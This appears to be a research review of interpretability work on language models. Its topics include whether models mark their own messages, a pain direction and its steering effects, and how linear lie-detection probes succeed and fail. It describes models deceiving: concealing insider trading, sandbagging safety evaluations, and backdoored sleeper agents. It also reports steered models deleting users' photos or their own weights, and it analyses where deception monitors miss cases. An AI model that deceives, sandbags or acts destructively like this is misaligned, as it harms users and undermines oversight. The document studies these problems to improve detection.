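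Eight models, including Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, reorganized their concepts in similar ways under these prompts, so the choice of model is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The result also shows that a single sentence assigning a character can change truth scores. Disputed claims may be easier to shift. Many of Darwin's false beliefs concern questions that science has since settled, so they resemble the general facts that did not shift in Gemma. Llama 3.1 8B also fits this pattern, since it rarely denied climate change even when playing a conservative, and many conservative claims kept a low truth score.

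But opposite day and the instruction to be dishonest disrupted probes even on ordinary facts. Those instructions directly reverse which answers are wanted, whereas asking the model to play Darwin does not. Ying and colleagues used the same model as the historical study, Llama 3.3 70B, so its truth scores are not especially resistant to disruption.

The last difference is in the model's earlier replies. By the end of the chakra script, they contain a series of strange claims that a correct answer would contradict. Neither a system prompt that introduces Darwin nor 32 facts about his life commits the model to such claims. Sturgeon and colleagues did write false claims into the model's turns for the challenge test, but they used that test to judge its replies, not to check whether those claims had shifted the truth scores.

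None of these studies varied the position, the subject, the scale and the preceding conversation separately. A direct test would have one model play Darwin in a long discussion where he defends the aether, and discuss the same material as the Assistant in a matched control. The researcher would then use a probe calibrated on ordinary facts to score the claim both as a remark by the user and as the model's answer to a question. If the scores changed only for Darwin's answers, the probe's direction would depend on who is speaking. If they also changed for the user's remarks, but only in the conversation with Darwin, the role would have changed how the model represents the claim even when someone else makes it.

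## Does a model mark which words are its own?

Comparing Darwin's answers with a user's remarks is only useful if the network represents the two differently. The same applies to any direction researchers want to interpret as being about the model itself, because if a network processed its own messages and everyone else's in the same way, no direction in its activations could respond only to its own. The chat template labels every message with a role, so the input always contains this information, but the activations on the words after the label may not.

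Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8B-Instruct*, found that the chat model could distinguish its own writing from human writing slightly better than chance, while the base model could not. They took the chat model's activations just before it said who wrote a text, and subtracted the mean for human texts from the mean for the model's own. Adding the resulting vector in the middle layers could make the model claim any text as its own, and subtracting it could make the model disown any text. But the texts that scored highest on this vector were cheerful and conversational, and the lowest were unpleasant or technical, so it may partly track the style of a typical chatbot.

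### One text in three roles

Li and colleagues avoid the problem of style by using the same text in the Assistant's, the user's and the system's message. They wrote 150 neutral descriptions, such as one of a ledger page with three entries, without "I" or "you" in them. At any one layer and token, they treat the activation $a_r$ for a message in role $r$ as a sum of three parts:

$$a_r \approx c + m_r\,u + e_r$$

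Here $c$ is the content, which is the same in every role. The factor $m_r$ equals 1 if the message is the Assistant's and 0 otherwise, so the offset $u$ appears only in the model's own role. The term $e_r$ contains everything else. Li and colleagues look for the mark $u$, which they call the self-index.

They measure it in three ways. One is the distance between the three versions of a text. If $D_{US}$ is the distance between the user and system versions, and $D_{AU}$ and $D_{AS}$ are their distances from the Assistant version, then

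$$R_A = \frac{D_{US}}{(D_{AU} + D_{AS})/2}$$

If the user and system versions are 2 units apart, and the Assistant version is 8 units from one and 10 from the other, $R_A$ is 2/9, or 0.22. A low value means the Assistant version is much farther from the other two than they are from each other. Li and colleagues compute the same ratio for the other two roles, and they count a layer as carrying the mark if the Assistant's ratio is the lowest for at least 80% of the 75 held-out texts. A model has the mark if at least one layer after the first third of the network meets this threshold.

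Another measure is how much the role changes the model's next-token predictions as it reads the message. The last is whether the difference persists, since the role label comes before the text and its effect could fade after a few words. In Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, the difference between an Assistant message and the same text from another source kept 99% of its size from the first third of the message to the last third. The difference between user and system messages kept 50%. When the researchers changed one ordinary word in a sentence before the text, for example from "hospital's" to "school's", the resulting difference kept 39%.

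Thirteen of 25 open-weight models have the mark by the distance measure. The other two measures broadly agree, but all three measure the same difference in activations, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The criterion can miss a weak mark. A model would fail if it separated user messages from system messages more strongly than it separated its own messages from both, even though it represents its own messages differently.

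### Which models recognize their messages

Li and colleagues also asked each model, "Who wrote the message before this question?", and had it choose between the AI assistant, the user and the system. Answering without written reasoning, Qwen3.8-27B gave "you" a probability of 0.77 when the text was in its own role and at most 0.07 otherwise. They counted a model as recognizing its own messages, which they call self-reference, if its rate of answering "you" was at least 0.10 higher for those messages than for either the user's or the system's.

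Seven models passed the recognition question, most of them only after written reasoning, and all seven have the mark. Six others have the mark but failed the question, and the remaining twelve failed it and lack the mark. If the mark and recognition were unrelated, the chance that all seven would be among the thirteen models with the mark is $\binom{13}{7}/\binom{25}{7}$, or about 0.004. The evidence is somewhat weaker than this figure suggests, because several models come from the same families.

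The 0.10 bar is also low. EXAONE-4.0.1-32B passed after it labeled 17% of its own messages and 5% of system messages as its own. Moonlight-16B-A3B, which does not have the mark, narrowly failed, with 66% for its own messages and 59% for the others.

Whether a model has the mark can depend on the conversation's layout and formatting. In the main test, the message comes first, which is unusual for an Assistant message. Google's Gemma-4-31B showed no mark there, but when the message followed a user's request, the model had a mark at the reply position and recognized its messages. Qwen3.8-27B's template inserts an empty reasoning block before earlier Assistant messages. When the researchers left out this block, the probability of "you" fell from 0.79 to 0.10 when the model answered without reasoning, though with reasoning it still identified 63% of its messages as its own. Other models, including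 Microsoft's phi-4, have the mark without such formatting.

Training probably determines whether a model develops the mark, since Qwen3.8-27B has it but Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.6-27B, which share its architecture, do not. Li and colleagues suspect that the mark forms when developers train models as agents, which have to distinguish their own records from tool results and user input. The researchers have not yet compared checkpoints from before and after such training.

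### Editing the mark

To test whether models use the mark, Li and colleagues edited it in six of the seven models that recognize their own messages. At each layer, they found the eight directions along which Assistant and user versions of the same text differed most. In a removal edit, they gave an Assistant message the user version's values along those directions and left the rest of the activation unchanged. In an installation edit, they gave a user message the Assistant version's values.

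They also tested the edits in a guessing game where the model is never asked who wrote anything. In one message, the writer claims to have chosen a secret number. If that message is in the model's own turn, the model is the setter and should reply "Go ahead", but if it is in the user's turn, the model should guess. The table shows four of the models, with game results for one of two versions of the rules. The rates after editing are calculated from the reported effects.

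| Model | Says "you" for its own message, before and after removal | Says "you" for a user message, before and after installation | Plays as setter after removal | Plays as setter after installation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, no reasoning | 0.80 → 0.04 | 0.04 → 0.53 | No change | +25 points |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.77 → 0.01 | 0.00 → 0.46 | −36 points | +72 points |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.99 → 0.03 | 0.00 → 0.51 | −100 points | +20 points |
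| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.38 → 0.00 | 0.00 → 0.03 | No change | +66 points |

Removal lowered the rate of "you" to 0.07 or less in every edited model. Installation was less reliable. In GLM-5.3-Flash, it barely affected the answer to the question but often made the model play as the setter. Models therefore seem to use the mark somewhat differently when answering the question than when playing the game. Two of the edited models are missing from the game results because they played as the setter no matter who had made the announcement.

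As a control, the researchers made the same edits along eight random directions per layer. These random edits changed the rate of "you" by at most 0.15 and the share of games played as setter by at most 0.02. The fitted edits had far larger effects for most models, but the smallest effect of a fitted removal was only 0.17, in a model that rarely claimed its messages before the edit. The edits did not cause general damage, since the models could still report the last number in the message and multiply two numbers with at least 93% accuracy.

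### The role and the author

The mark shows which role the template has assigned to a message, not necessarily who wrote it. None of the tested models wrote the page about the ledger, so a model that truthfully denied writing it would have failed the recognition test. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found that some models do deny writing words that researchers have placed in their turn, and that an unfamiliar style makes this more likely.

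Asvin G. and Lindsey measured the effects of role and authorship separately. They had Llama 3.1 70B Instruct and four other chat models reply to 20 prompts. They then ran Llama on every reply, formatted as an Assistant message, as a user message and without any template. Llama's next-token predictions were more confident on its own replies than on the other models' replies in all three formats, and the Assistant format made them more confident still. The base model's predictions were about as confident on its chat version's replies as on other models' replies.

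Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that models tend to rate an action as safer when it appears in their own turn than when a user presents it, especially if they actually produced it.

None of this shows what a model tends to do. A model that seeks power and one that doesn't would both benefit from tracking which messages are their own, and both could mark the same text in the same way.

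### A proposed test for power-seeking

The design could still help researchers interpret a power-seeking direction, though Li and colleagues tested it only on neutral texts. In a related test of their pain direction, Tagliabue and colleagues swapped the user's and the assistant's lines.

A researcher could write two sentences, such as "I have kept administrator rights on the server in case they are useful later" and "I have given up administrator rights on the server because the job is done." Each would go into an Assistant, a user and a system message. If $s_r$ is the score on the power-seeking direction in role $r$, the quantity to compare across roles is

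$$\Delta_r = s_r(\text{kept the rights}) - s_r(\text{gave them up})$$

The subtraction is necessary because the power-seeking direction might overlap with the mark, in which case everything in the Assistant's turn would score higher, including recipes. Suppose the first sentence scores 3.0 in the Assistant's turn and 2.0 in the user's, while the second scores 1.2 and 0.2. Then $\Delta_r$ is 1.8 in both roles, so the first sentence's extra point in the Assistant's turn comes from the role alone and not from a stronger response to the model's own power-seeking.

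The test should use a model that has the mark in the chosen layout. These are the main possible results:

| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| $\Delta_r$ is about equal in all roles | The direction tracks power-seeking as a subject, or as a trait of whoever is speaking |
| $\Delta_r$ is larger in the Assistant's turn | The direction responds to power-seeking combined with the model's own role |
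| $\Delta_r$ is smaller in the Assistant's turn | The model may represent the first sentence as out of character for the Assistant |

Equal values would fit both the subject and the character readings. "I" refers to the speaker in every role, and the emotion vectors for the present speaker were also similar for the human and the Assistant. To distinguish the two readings, the researcher could then rewrite the sentences to be about an absent technician. $\Delta_r$ should stay similar if the direction tracks the subject and shrink if it tracks the speaker's character.

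A larger value in the Assistant's turn could be due to surprise, since a model that usually defers would give the first sentence a low probability there. To check this, the researcher could replace that sentence with an equally improbable but harmless one, such as a claim that the Assistant has translated the server logs into Latin. The researcher could also use the removal edit here. If it lowered $\Delta_r$ to the value for user messages, and random edits did not, the difference would depend on the mark. But the researcher wrote the sentence, so even this result would not show that the model is inclined to keep such rights.

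Equal values would not show that the direction is merely a concept, either, because a model's preferences can affect how it processes the user's turn. Nguyen (2026), in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, gave models a user message saying that a coin flip would decide whether the user requested a harmless task or a harmful one. The message stopped just before the result, so the models were predicting the user's words. Base models mostly treated the coin as fair, but the chat version of Qwen 2.5 14B gave the result leading to the harmless task, which the Assistant prefers, a probability 66 percentage points higher than the other result.

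Training on the Assistant's replies alone can reverse this bias. In Llama 3.1 8B, the bias was +8 points before fine-tuning, −14 after fine-tuning on bad advice about extreme sports, and −17 after fine-tuning on risky financial advice. Nguyen notes that the user messages in that training were benign, so nothing in them suggested that users would make harmful requests.

If a tendency to seek power spread in the same way, it could raise the scores in all three roles equally, and $\Delta_r$ would not distinguish it from a concept. To detect it, the researcher would have to repeat the test on a checkpoint from before the training that produced the tendency.

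## Can a direction separate the model's own case from someone else's?

Tagliabue and colleagues ran an unusually full set of tests on whether a direction for pain represents the model's own case or someone else's. The third version of their paper, dated October 31, 2026, covers 25 models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Other researchers could run the same tests on a power-seeking direction but might get different results, because harm reaches a model through someone else's message, whereas the model itself would seek power.

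### Building and cleaning the direction

The researchers wrote 200 sentences in ten categories. Five categories describe pain: physical injury, grief, humiliation, having to act against one's values, and repeated failure or confusion. The other five are controls: threats that cause fear but no harm, anger and disgust, bad news about the world, harmless bodily sensations, and neutral statements. Every sentence ended with "I feel:", and the researchers saved the activation at the colon. They then subtracted the average activation for the controls from the average for the painful sentences to get a vector $v$.

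The control sentences also differ from each other in ways that have nothing to do with pain, and $v$ may overlap with those differences by accident. To reduce this, the researchers found the directions $u_1, \dots, u_k$ that together explain half of the variance among the controls, and removed them:

$$v' = v - \sum_{i=1}^{k}(u_i \cdot v)\,u_i$$

They then scaled $v'$ to length 1. They did all this twice, once with fixed-template sentences and once with freer ones, and averaged the two scores in most of the self-versus-other tests.

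How distinct pain looks from other unpleasant states depends on what the researchers subtract. The pain direction from the freer sentences has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the fear direction and 0.21 with the negative emotion direction. When the researchers computed all the directions against the same neutral sentences, the similarities rose to 0.58 and 0.77. The pain direction therefore leaves out most of what pain shares with fear and anger.

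Injury accounts for some of the remainder. Sentences that describe an injury but say the person feels no pain scored lower than painful sentences in every model, and higher than all the other controls. The score also depends on who is in pain. Changing "I" to "she" or "they" in the painful sentences lowered the average score from +0.84 to −0.07 standard deviations.

Ferrara examined this difference in three of the models, partly in reply to a public release arguing that the direction only tracks pain as a topic. He found that first-person pain sentences scored about twice as far above their controls as third-person ones did. The pronoun alone explained little of this, since first- and third-person control sentences were hard to tell apart by their scores on the direction. But a direction computed from third-person sentences had a cosine similarity of 0.63 to 0.73 with the original, so the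 original direction mostly represents pain regardless of who has it.

### Harm to the model and a suffering user

The main test uses 420 short conversations. In 220 of them, the user mistreats the model, for example by gaslighting it, rejecting its work or threatening to shut it down. In another 100, the user is suffering, and the remaining 100 are ordinary chats and requests. The researchers took the activation just before the model replied, and expressed each score as the number of standard deviations above or below that model's average over all 420 conversations. They later scored 60 kind messages on the same scale.

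| Conversations | Pain | Fear | Negative emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| User mistreats the model | +0.43 | +0.16 | +0.23 |
| User is suffering | −0.60 | +0.38 | +0.29 |
| Ordinary conversation | −0.35 | −0.74 | −0.79 |
| User is kind to the model | −0.03 | −0.65 | −0.58 |

Mistreatment of the model scored higher on pain than the user's suffering in all 25 models. The user's suffering scored higher on fear and negative emotion, so the models do represent the user's situation as a bad one. The "I feel:" ending doesn't explain the gap on pain, because the researchers used the same ending for the other two directions.

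Threats of shutdown scored +0.70 on fear and only +0.23 on pain. Anyone studying self-preservation with a general direction for "bad things happening to the model" would mix these two responses.

Users with a migraine, a broken arm or a kidney stone produced the lowest pain score of all 21 categories, −1.43, well below the score for factual questions. This doesn't fit a direction for pain in general. It doesn't fit one for the model's own pain either, because the model isn't the one in pain whether it reads about a broken arm or a factual question. The difference may come from the reply the model is preparing. The negative end of the direction promotes words such as "calm" and "concern", and a model that reads about a broken arm is probably about to express concern. Salvaggio (2026), in *What the ‘AI Torture Chamber’ Debate Got Wrong About the Research*, similarly infers that the far end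 of the axis holds what the researchers subtracted, including concern. The emotion vectors taken from stories also predicted the tone of the coming reply at this position. If the pain direction does too, part of the gap between the scores for the model's mistreatment and the user's suffering comes from the difference between a defensive or apologetic reply and a sympathetic one.

### The same words aimed at someone else

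The two groups of conversations also differ in content, since one contains hostility and the other contains grief and illness. Tagliabue and colleagues tried three controls for this.

The researchers first repeated the whole procedure with four sets of static word embeddings. The gap between mistreatment and user suffering was 1.03 standard deviations in the language models, but ranged from −0.44 to +0.30 in the embeddings. The words in the conversations therefore don't produce the gap by themselves. They may explain some of the low score for physical pain, which also ranked last or second to last in three of the four sets of embeddings.

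The kind messages test whether the direction just responds to sentences about "you". They scored 0.46 below mistreatment, so being addressed is not enough to produce a high score. But they also scored 0.32 above ordinary conversation, about 40% of the distance between ordinary conversation and mistreatment. That increase may arise because the messages are about the model, though the researchers point out that philosophical and creative requests, which are not about the model, scored about as high.

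In the third control, the user says the hostile words about themselves, so that "You're an idiot" becomes "I'm an idiot". The pain score fell from +0.58 to +0.12 for insults, from +0.70 to +0.19 for denials of personhood, and from +0.25 to −0.15 for harsh criticism. Scores for fear and negative emotion fell much less. About half of the rise over ordinary conversation remained even though nobody was attacking the model. Users who berate themselves may also come across as suffering, which lowers the score for a different reason and makes the comparison less clean.

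Ferrara quoted the same 20 insults and threats in three settings, where the target was the assistant, a coworker who had not heard them yet, or the user, whose partner had said them. The assistant replies in all three, so only the target changes. He subtracted the score for neutral requests in the same setting and computed a separate pain direction at every layer.

| Model | Layers where harm to the assistant scored significantly highest |
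|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3 of 32 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 6 of 28 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 15 of 64 |

Most of these layers are in the first half of the network. At the middle layers that Tagliabue and colleagues used for this comparison, harm to the assistant scored highest in Qwen 2.5 7B and tied with harm to the coworker in the other two models. In most later layers, harm to somebody else scored higher. Insults to the assistant still scored well above neutral requests, so the direction does respond to harm to the model, but generally not more strongly than to harm to other people. Ferrara used only one set of sentences and one setting per target, but his result suggests that a good deal of the original gap came from comparing insults with grief. A researcher could also reach opposite conclusions about the same model by choosing a different layer.

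### Changing who is about to reply

In a normal chat, the network, the Assistant, the current character and the next speaker are all the same, and Tagliabue and colleagues tried to separate them. They first rewrote 159 of the 220 mistreatment scenarios to describe things that could happen to anyone, because a person can't be threatened with shutdown. With the rewritten scenarios, the baseline gap was 1.07.

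In the user-assistant swap, the assistant says every line, including the insults. The researchers took the activation just before the user's answer. For the character tests, they removed the chat template and labeled the parties "Speaker 1" and "Speaker 2". Speaker 1 asks "Who are you?" and Speaker 2 gives one of nine identities: the model's own name, Claude, a fictional AI, a nurse, Marie Curie, a talking dog, a talking teapot, a masochist or a sadist. In the fiction test, the hostile message is a line that one character says to another in a book the user is writing.

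| Condition | Gap in standard deviations | Raw gap compared with baseline | Same comparison for a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten baseline | 1.07 | 1 | 1 |
| User-assistant swap | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| Nine characters | 1.16 to 1.33 | 1.00 to 1.12 | 0.60 to 0.94 |
| Fiction | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.14 |

The first two columns of numbers measure the same gap in different units. If $\Delta$ is the average raw score for harm minus the average for suffering, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of all the scores in that condition, then

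$$\text{standardized gap} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{test}}}{\sigma_{\text{test}}}, \qquad \text{gap ratio} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{test}}}{\Delta_{\text{baseline}}}$$

The standardized gap doesn't show shrinkage that affects all the scores equally. Suppose the baseline has a raw gap of 10.7 and a standard deviation of 10, which gives a standardized gap of 1.07. The fiction frame reduces the raw gap to 22% of its baseline value, or about 2.4. It also reduces the spread of all the scores to 50–58% of baseline, say to 5.4, so the standardized gap is still 0.44. The published figure of 0.55 is somewhat higher because it is an average over models, whereas the ratios are medians. For the characters, the researchers divided by the gap with speaker labels and no identity, which was also 1.07 standard deviations.

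Tagliabue and colleagues find these results consistent with a direction that tracks the reply position. The gap remains when the user is the one about to reply and under every change of character, but it shrinks sharply when the harm happens to someone who is neither speaking nor about to speak. Salvaggio similarly suggests that the direction represents the first-person standpoint of the next speaker, whoever that is, because the researchers made it from sentences that contain "I" and "my" and stop just before naming a feeling.

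The researchers nevertheless write that they "do not consider any of our tests on self-identity conclusive". They always measured at the point where somebody was about to reply, so they can't separate the effect of that position from any representation the model has of itself. They also can't tell whether the models adopted the characters. For the masochist, the instruction-tuned models' replies were clearly in character 22% of the time and clearly out of character 17%. The rest were ambiguous or garbled. Base models often just repeated the line stating their identity.

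The character tests have a further limit, even if every model played its part perfectly. A direction that tracks the current character's pain should give an insulted teapot the same score as an insulted nurse, because each is the target of the insult. The results from the nine characters are therefore evidence against a direction reserved for the Assistant, but not against one that tracks whichever character the model is playing. The preference tests differ because a sadist and the Assistant wanted different things, so the scores could follow one or the other.

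The fiction result is also weaker than it looks, because the gap on a random direction shrank to 0.14 of its baseline, even more than the gap on the pain direction. The random gap was small to begin with, though, and its ratio is less stable. Putting a conversation inside a book may leave less information about who is attacking whom at the point where the model replies, whichever direction the researcher measures. The swap ratio of 0.77 is likewise weak evidence of a modest preference for the model's own role, of the kind a self-index could produce, because the gaps on fear (0.67) and the random direction (0.64) shrank at least as much.

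The results weakly suggest an effect specific to AI. On the original scenarios, harms that only an AI can suffer scored about 0.09 standard deviations lower (95% interval 0.04 to 0.14) when the model had a human, animal or teapot identity, but no lower when it had the Claude or fictional AI identity. A direction tied to the model's idea of itself would produce this drop, but so would one that responds to whether a threat makes sense for its target.

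A three-party conversation could separate two of the remaining possibilities. If the first speaker insults the second and the third is about to reply, a direction for the next speaker's pain should score low, and one for the pain of whoever is being addressed should score high. A similar test for power-seeking could have the first speaker offer the second control of a server while the third prepares to answer.

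### Adding and removing the direction

Tagliabue and colleagues also tested whether the direction affects what a model does, which these scores don't measure. They gave all 25 models neutral sentences ending in "I feel:", such as one about putting receipts in a drawer, and steered the models with the direction as they continued the text. As the steering got stronger, the continuations went from vague discomfort to statements of worthlessness and failure, and then to repetition or nonsense. The words "pain" and "hurt" appeared in only 9.9% of continuations from instruction-tuned models and 0.8% from base models.

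They then gave models a choice between two buttons. Most of the detailed results come from a version of Qwen 2.5 32B that they had fine-tuned to stop denying that it has feelings, because the released model answered every question about its state with a denial. The table shows how often this version chose the destructive button.

| Choice | No steering | Random | Fear | Sadness | Pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
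| Delete the user's photos or turn on a lamp | 0% | 8% | 7% | 10% | 83% |
| Delete its own weights or turn on a lamp | 1.5% | 15% | 15% | 36% | 88% |
| Delete the user's photos or do nothing | 0% | 13% | 3% | 59% | 75% |
| Delete another model's weights or do nothing | 0% | 21% | 10% | 44% | 58% |
| Delete its own weights or do nothing | 5% | 21% | 9% | 58% | 75% |

The effect is large, and in a further run no more than 5 of 100 random directions matched it on any of four such comparisons. However, the steered model deleted itself as readily as it deleted the user's photos, so the vector does not favor the model over others in these choices, and the effect does not look like self-protection.

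It may not be a preference either. The researchers asked which button would be better to press and, separately, which would be worse. The unsteered model always gave opposite answers. The steered model named the harmful button both times on 52% of prompts, and it never called the harmful button better and the harmless one worse. The vector seems to pull the model toward the harmful button whichever question it is asked.

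The steering was also far stronger than in the emotion experiments, with an added vector roughly 60% as long as a typical activation rather than 5%. At half that strength, most choices stayed close to those of the unsteered model. The researchers also ran 140 conversations in which the user mistreated the model, without adding a vector. The direction is active in such conversations, but the model never chose the destructive button in 560 trials, so the direction doesn't lead to this choice at its natural level.

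The first version of the paper made a stronger claim, that models harm users to relieve their own pain. In that experiment, one button switched off the steering and another was falsely described as doing so. Models pressed again less often after the working button, which looked like relief. But the difference was almost as large when the researchers steered with a random direction (52 percentage points, compared with 58 for pain), so it shows that the model's behavior depends on whether any steering is on. When relief had no downside, the model steered with pain chose it less often than the unsteered model did (56% of the time, compared with 86%).

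The paper lists three independent reanalyses of its first version, and reports that replications using the released code and logs reached similar conclusions about this difference. One replication, by Allchin and two coauthors, is titled *Steering, not relief-seeking*. The later versions of the paper omit the claim about relief. The reanalyses don't cover the swap, character and fiction tests, which Tagliabue and colleagues added in the third version.

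Ferrara's experiments check part of the later work. He ran the lamp comparison himself on the same fine-tuned model and got 83.4% for pain and 15.8% for sadness. He also found that the order of the buttons matters a great deal. One button promises relief but deletes the user's files. When he steered the released model with pain, it chose that button in 67% of trials if the prompt described it first, and in 9% if the prompt described it second.

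Removing the direction had almost no effect. For a direction $\hat v$ of length 1, the researchers changed every matrix $W$ that writes to the residual stream into

$$W' = W - \hat v\,\hat v^{\top} W$$

so that the network could no longer write anything along $\hat v$. They then gave the models 100 of the most hostile conversations. In 24 of the 25 models, the replies were essentially the same as before. The exception was Gemma 2 2B Instruct, the smallest instruction-tuned model. With the directions from both sets of sentences removed, it took hostility for a joke in 26 of 100 replies. It did so in 6 or 17 replies when the researchers removed only one of the two, and in none when they removed nothing or removed a fear, negative-emotion or random direction instead. To the remark "You think nothing. You feel nothing", it answered, "That's a good one!"

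This null result would be stronger evidence against the direction if the intact models had shown distress that could disappear. Instead, they mostly agreed with the user or said that an AI has no feelings, and a model can do either without a pain direction. A similar experiment on power-seeking should therefore start with a model that takes unneeded permissions. If removing the direction didn't change that behavior, the network would have to be producing it without the direction.

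### Asking the model about itself and about another

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* shows why asking a model directly whose state is involved doesn't remove the need for a third-person control. The researchers told each of two models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, that they would inject a "thought" into its activations on half of the trials, and asked whether it detected one. They injected vectors for 821 words. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an injection in 4% to 54% of its coherent answers and Llama in 4% to 32%. Neither model reported an injection when there was none.

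In the third-person control, the model judged another AI from a transcript that contained no evidence either way, while the vector was still in the judging model's activations. At many layers, it answered yes about the other AI about as often as it had about itself. Its yes answers at those layers more likely come from a bias toward yes on questions of this form than from detecting something.

Some early layers did show an advantage for the first person, but steering at those layers also made Qwen more likely to affirm absurd claims. At one layer and strength, in 29% of trials it affirmed that it could feel its hands, and in 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injections into itself more often than either.

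An earlier version of the paper treated this advantage as evidence that the models have direct access to their own states. The authors lost confidence in that interpretation after rewriting the long transcript to be about "yourself" instead of "another AI model". This first-person version produced rates as low as the third-person one, so much of the difference had come from prompt length. With a short prompt about another model, the third-person rates rose, though they often stayed below the first-person rates.

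Ferrara ran a comparable test with the pain direction. He kept the vector active while the models answered questions about either their own state or the emotional tone of a neutral passage by someone else. At about the strength used in the button experiments, the models named pain in at most 1.9% of reports about themselves, even though a probe on activations from his main runs could tell injected pain from injected sadness almost perfectly. At a higher strength, the vector affected both kinds of answer about equally in Llama 3.1 8B, which named pain in 37.8% of reports about itself and 38.3% of judgments about the passage.

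Prompt length could affect the pain scores too. Moving an insult into a novel changes its target, but it also adds text and changes the layout before the point of measurement. A closer control would keep the novel in the prompt and have the user then insult the model directly, in a message of the same length.

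## Do lie-detection probes read an intention or a subject?

Deception, like power-seeking and unlike pain, is something a model does rather than something that happens to it. Researchers have built many more probes for deception than for power-seeking, and have tested the deception probes on harder cases.

Suppose a researcher tells a model to lie in half of its answers and trains a probe to identify those answers. The probe could learn to detect the subject of lying, because the instruction mentions it, or the character of a liar, because the model is playing one. Or it could learn to detect a present intent to mislead, which is what a monitor needs. Even that intent would not be a disposition to lie, since an honest person can tell a single lie.

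### Probes made from instructed lies

An early success came in 2024, when Anthropic tested probes on "sleeper agents", backdoored models it had trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. One probe was the difference between the model's mean activations on two texts, the question "Are you a helpful AI?" answered with "no" and with "yes". At the last token of a coding request, before the model had written anything, the probe separated 2023 prompts from 2024 prompts with an AUC of 0.993. It did not separate them on other requests, where the model behaves normally, so it was not just detecting the date.

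The question about helpfulness mattered less than it seems. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953, and pairs based on simple factual questions reached up to 0.987. The two conditions are so far apart in these models' activations that many directions separate them. The researchers warn that the backdoor training may have caused this large separation.

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B, which had no backdoor. They trained one probe on contrasting instructions and another on short role-plays in which a character has a reason to lie or to tell the truth. For the first probe, they put the same true scientific facts after an instruction to be honest and after an instruction to be dishonest, and took activations from the words of the fact. Since the facts were true in both cases, the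 probe had to distinguish them by whatever trace the instruction left on the words that followed, rather than by whether the statement was false.

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compares 2,000 probes and concludes that those made from pairs of instructions detect deceptive intent rather than particular content. Both instructions in a pair are used with the same facts, so these probes aren't detecting the content of the statement. But they could be detecting the character of a dishonest speaker, or the topic the instruction raises, instead of intent.

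Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested their probes in scenarios where Llama behaved deceptively, for example by concealing insider trading or deliberately doing badly on a safety evaluation. Their probe separated honest from deceptive responses with AUCs of 0.96 to 0.999. At a threshold that flagged 1% of unrelated chats, it caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses.

The probe's errors suggest that it detects more than an intention to deceive. Apollo Research's *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), a short post about the same work, reports that the probe also fires on honest confessions of earlier deception, and far less on unrelated chat. Someone confessing has lied and is talking about lying, but isn't misleading anyone at that moment, so the probe may partly detect text related to deception. The 1% false-alarm rate comes from unrelated chat, which is an easy case,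 so it doesn't show how often a monitor at a bank would flag honest reports about insider trading.

Given only the transcripts, GPT-4o detected the deception about as well as the best probes did. The deception was evidently visible in the text, so a probe could have succeeded by using Llama's representation of a story about a dishonest trader.

*AgentDecept* (2026) ran transcripts of Google's Gemini working as an agent through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash. A probe on GLM's activations identified the transcripts in which Gemini had falsified something, with an AUC of 0.979. GLM had falsified nothing, so the probe must have used GLM's representation of what the agent in the transcript was doing. At a threshold that flagged 1% of neutral turns, the probe found only 19% of these transcripts, so a monitor can miss most cases even with a very high AUC.

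### Sarcasm, translation and obedience

In *Position*, a call for stronger evidence in misalignment research, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) tested both Llama probes on responses that contain deceptive-sounding text but deceive nobody. In these responses, the model made sarcastic remarks about the Mona Lisa, played a game called Wrong Answers Only, spoke as a medieval peasant, recited an actor's line, or translated an office worker's invented excuse into Spanish. The probes often had high false-alarm rates on these responses.

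Flagging the translation is a clearer mistake than flagging the game. In the game, the model says things it represents as false, so a detector of falsehoods should fire, although a detector of intent should not. A translator makes no claim about the excuse, so a probe that flags the translation is responding to a lie that somebody else tells in the text.

A probe can also learn to detect whether an answer obeys the prompt. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) asked three models nearly 1,500 yes/no questions, first as the Assistant and then as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the Assistant would say. In their basic test, they kept each answer with the prompt that produced it, so the prompt alone revealed the label. In a stricter version, they put both answers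 under the character's prompt. They also wrote problems in which only the wrong answer followed a formatting instruction. For instance, the model had to give the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and the choices were "(13)" and "[11]".

The table shows how well four of the probes ranked true answers above false ones in Llama 3.3 70B, as AUCs.

| Probe | Answers under their own prompts | Both under the character's prompt | Only the false answer obeys |
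|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed lies (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-played lies (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Helpfulness question (Anthropic) | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.046 |
| New probe (von Klinski) | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

Obedience explains the instructed probe's errors better than the character's beliefs do. The score of 0.438 could reflect those beliefs, since a flat-earther who says that the Earth is flat is being sincere. But the formatting problems involve no such character, and there the same probe rated the obedient wrong answer as more honest in 83% of comparisons. In another test, a character privately held a false belief but was not instructed to voice it, and the probe mostly favored the truth (0.747).

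The new probe did well partly because its training data include true answers that break an instruction. The retrained opposite-day probe's data include them too. Von Klinski and colleagues expect that other confounds remain. On Gemma 4, an older probe passed all the tests for known confounds but scored only 0.171 when both answers were given under the character's prompt.

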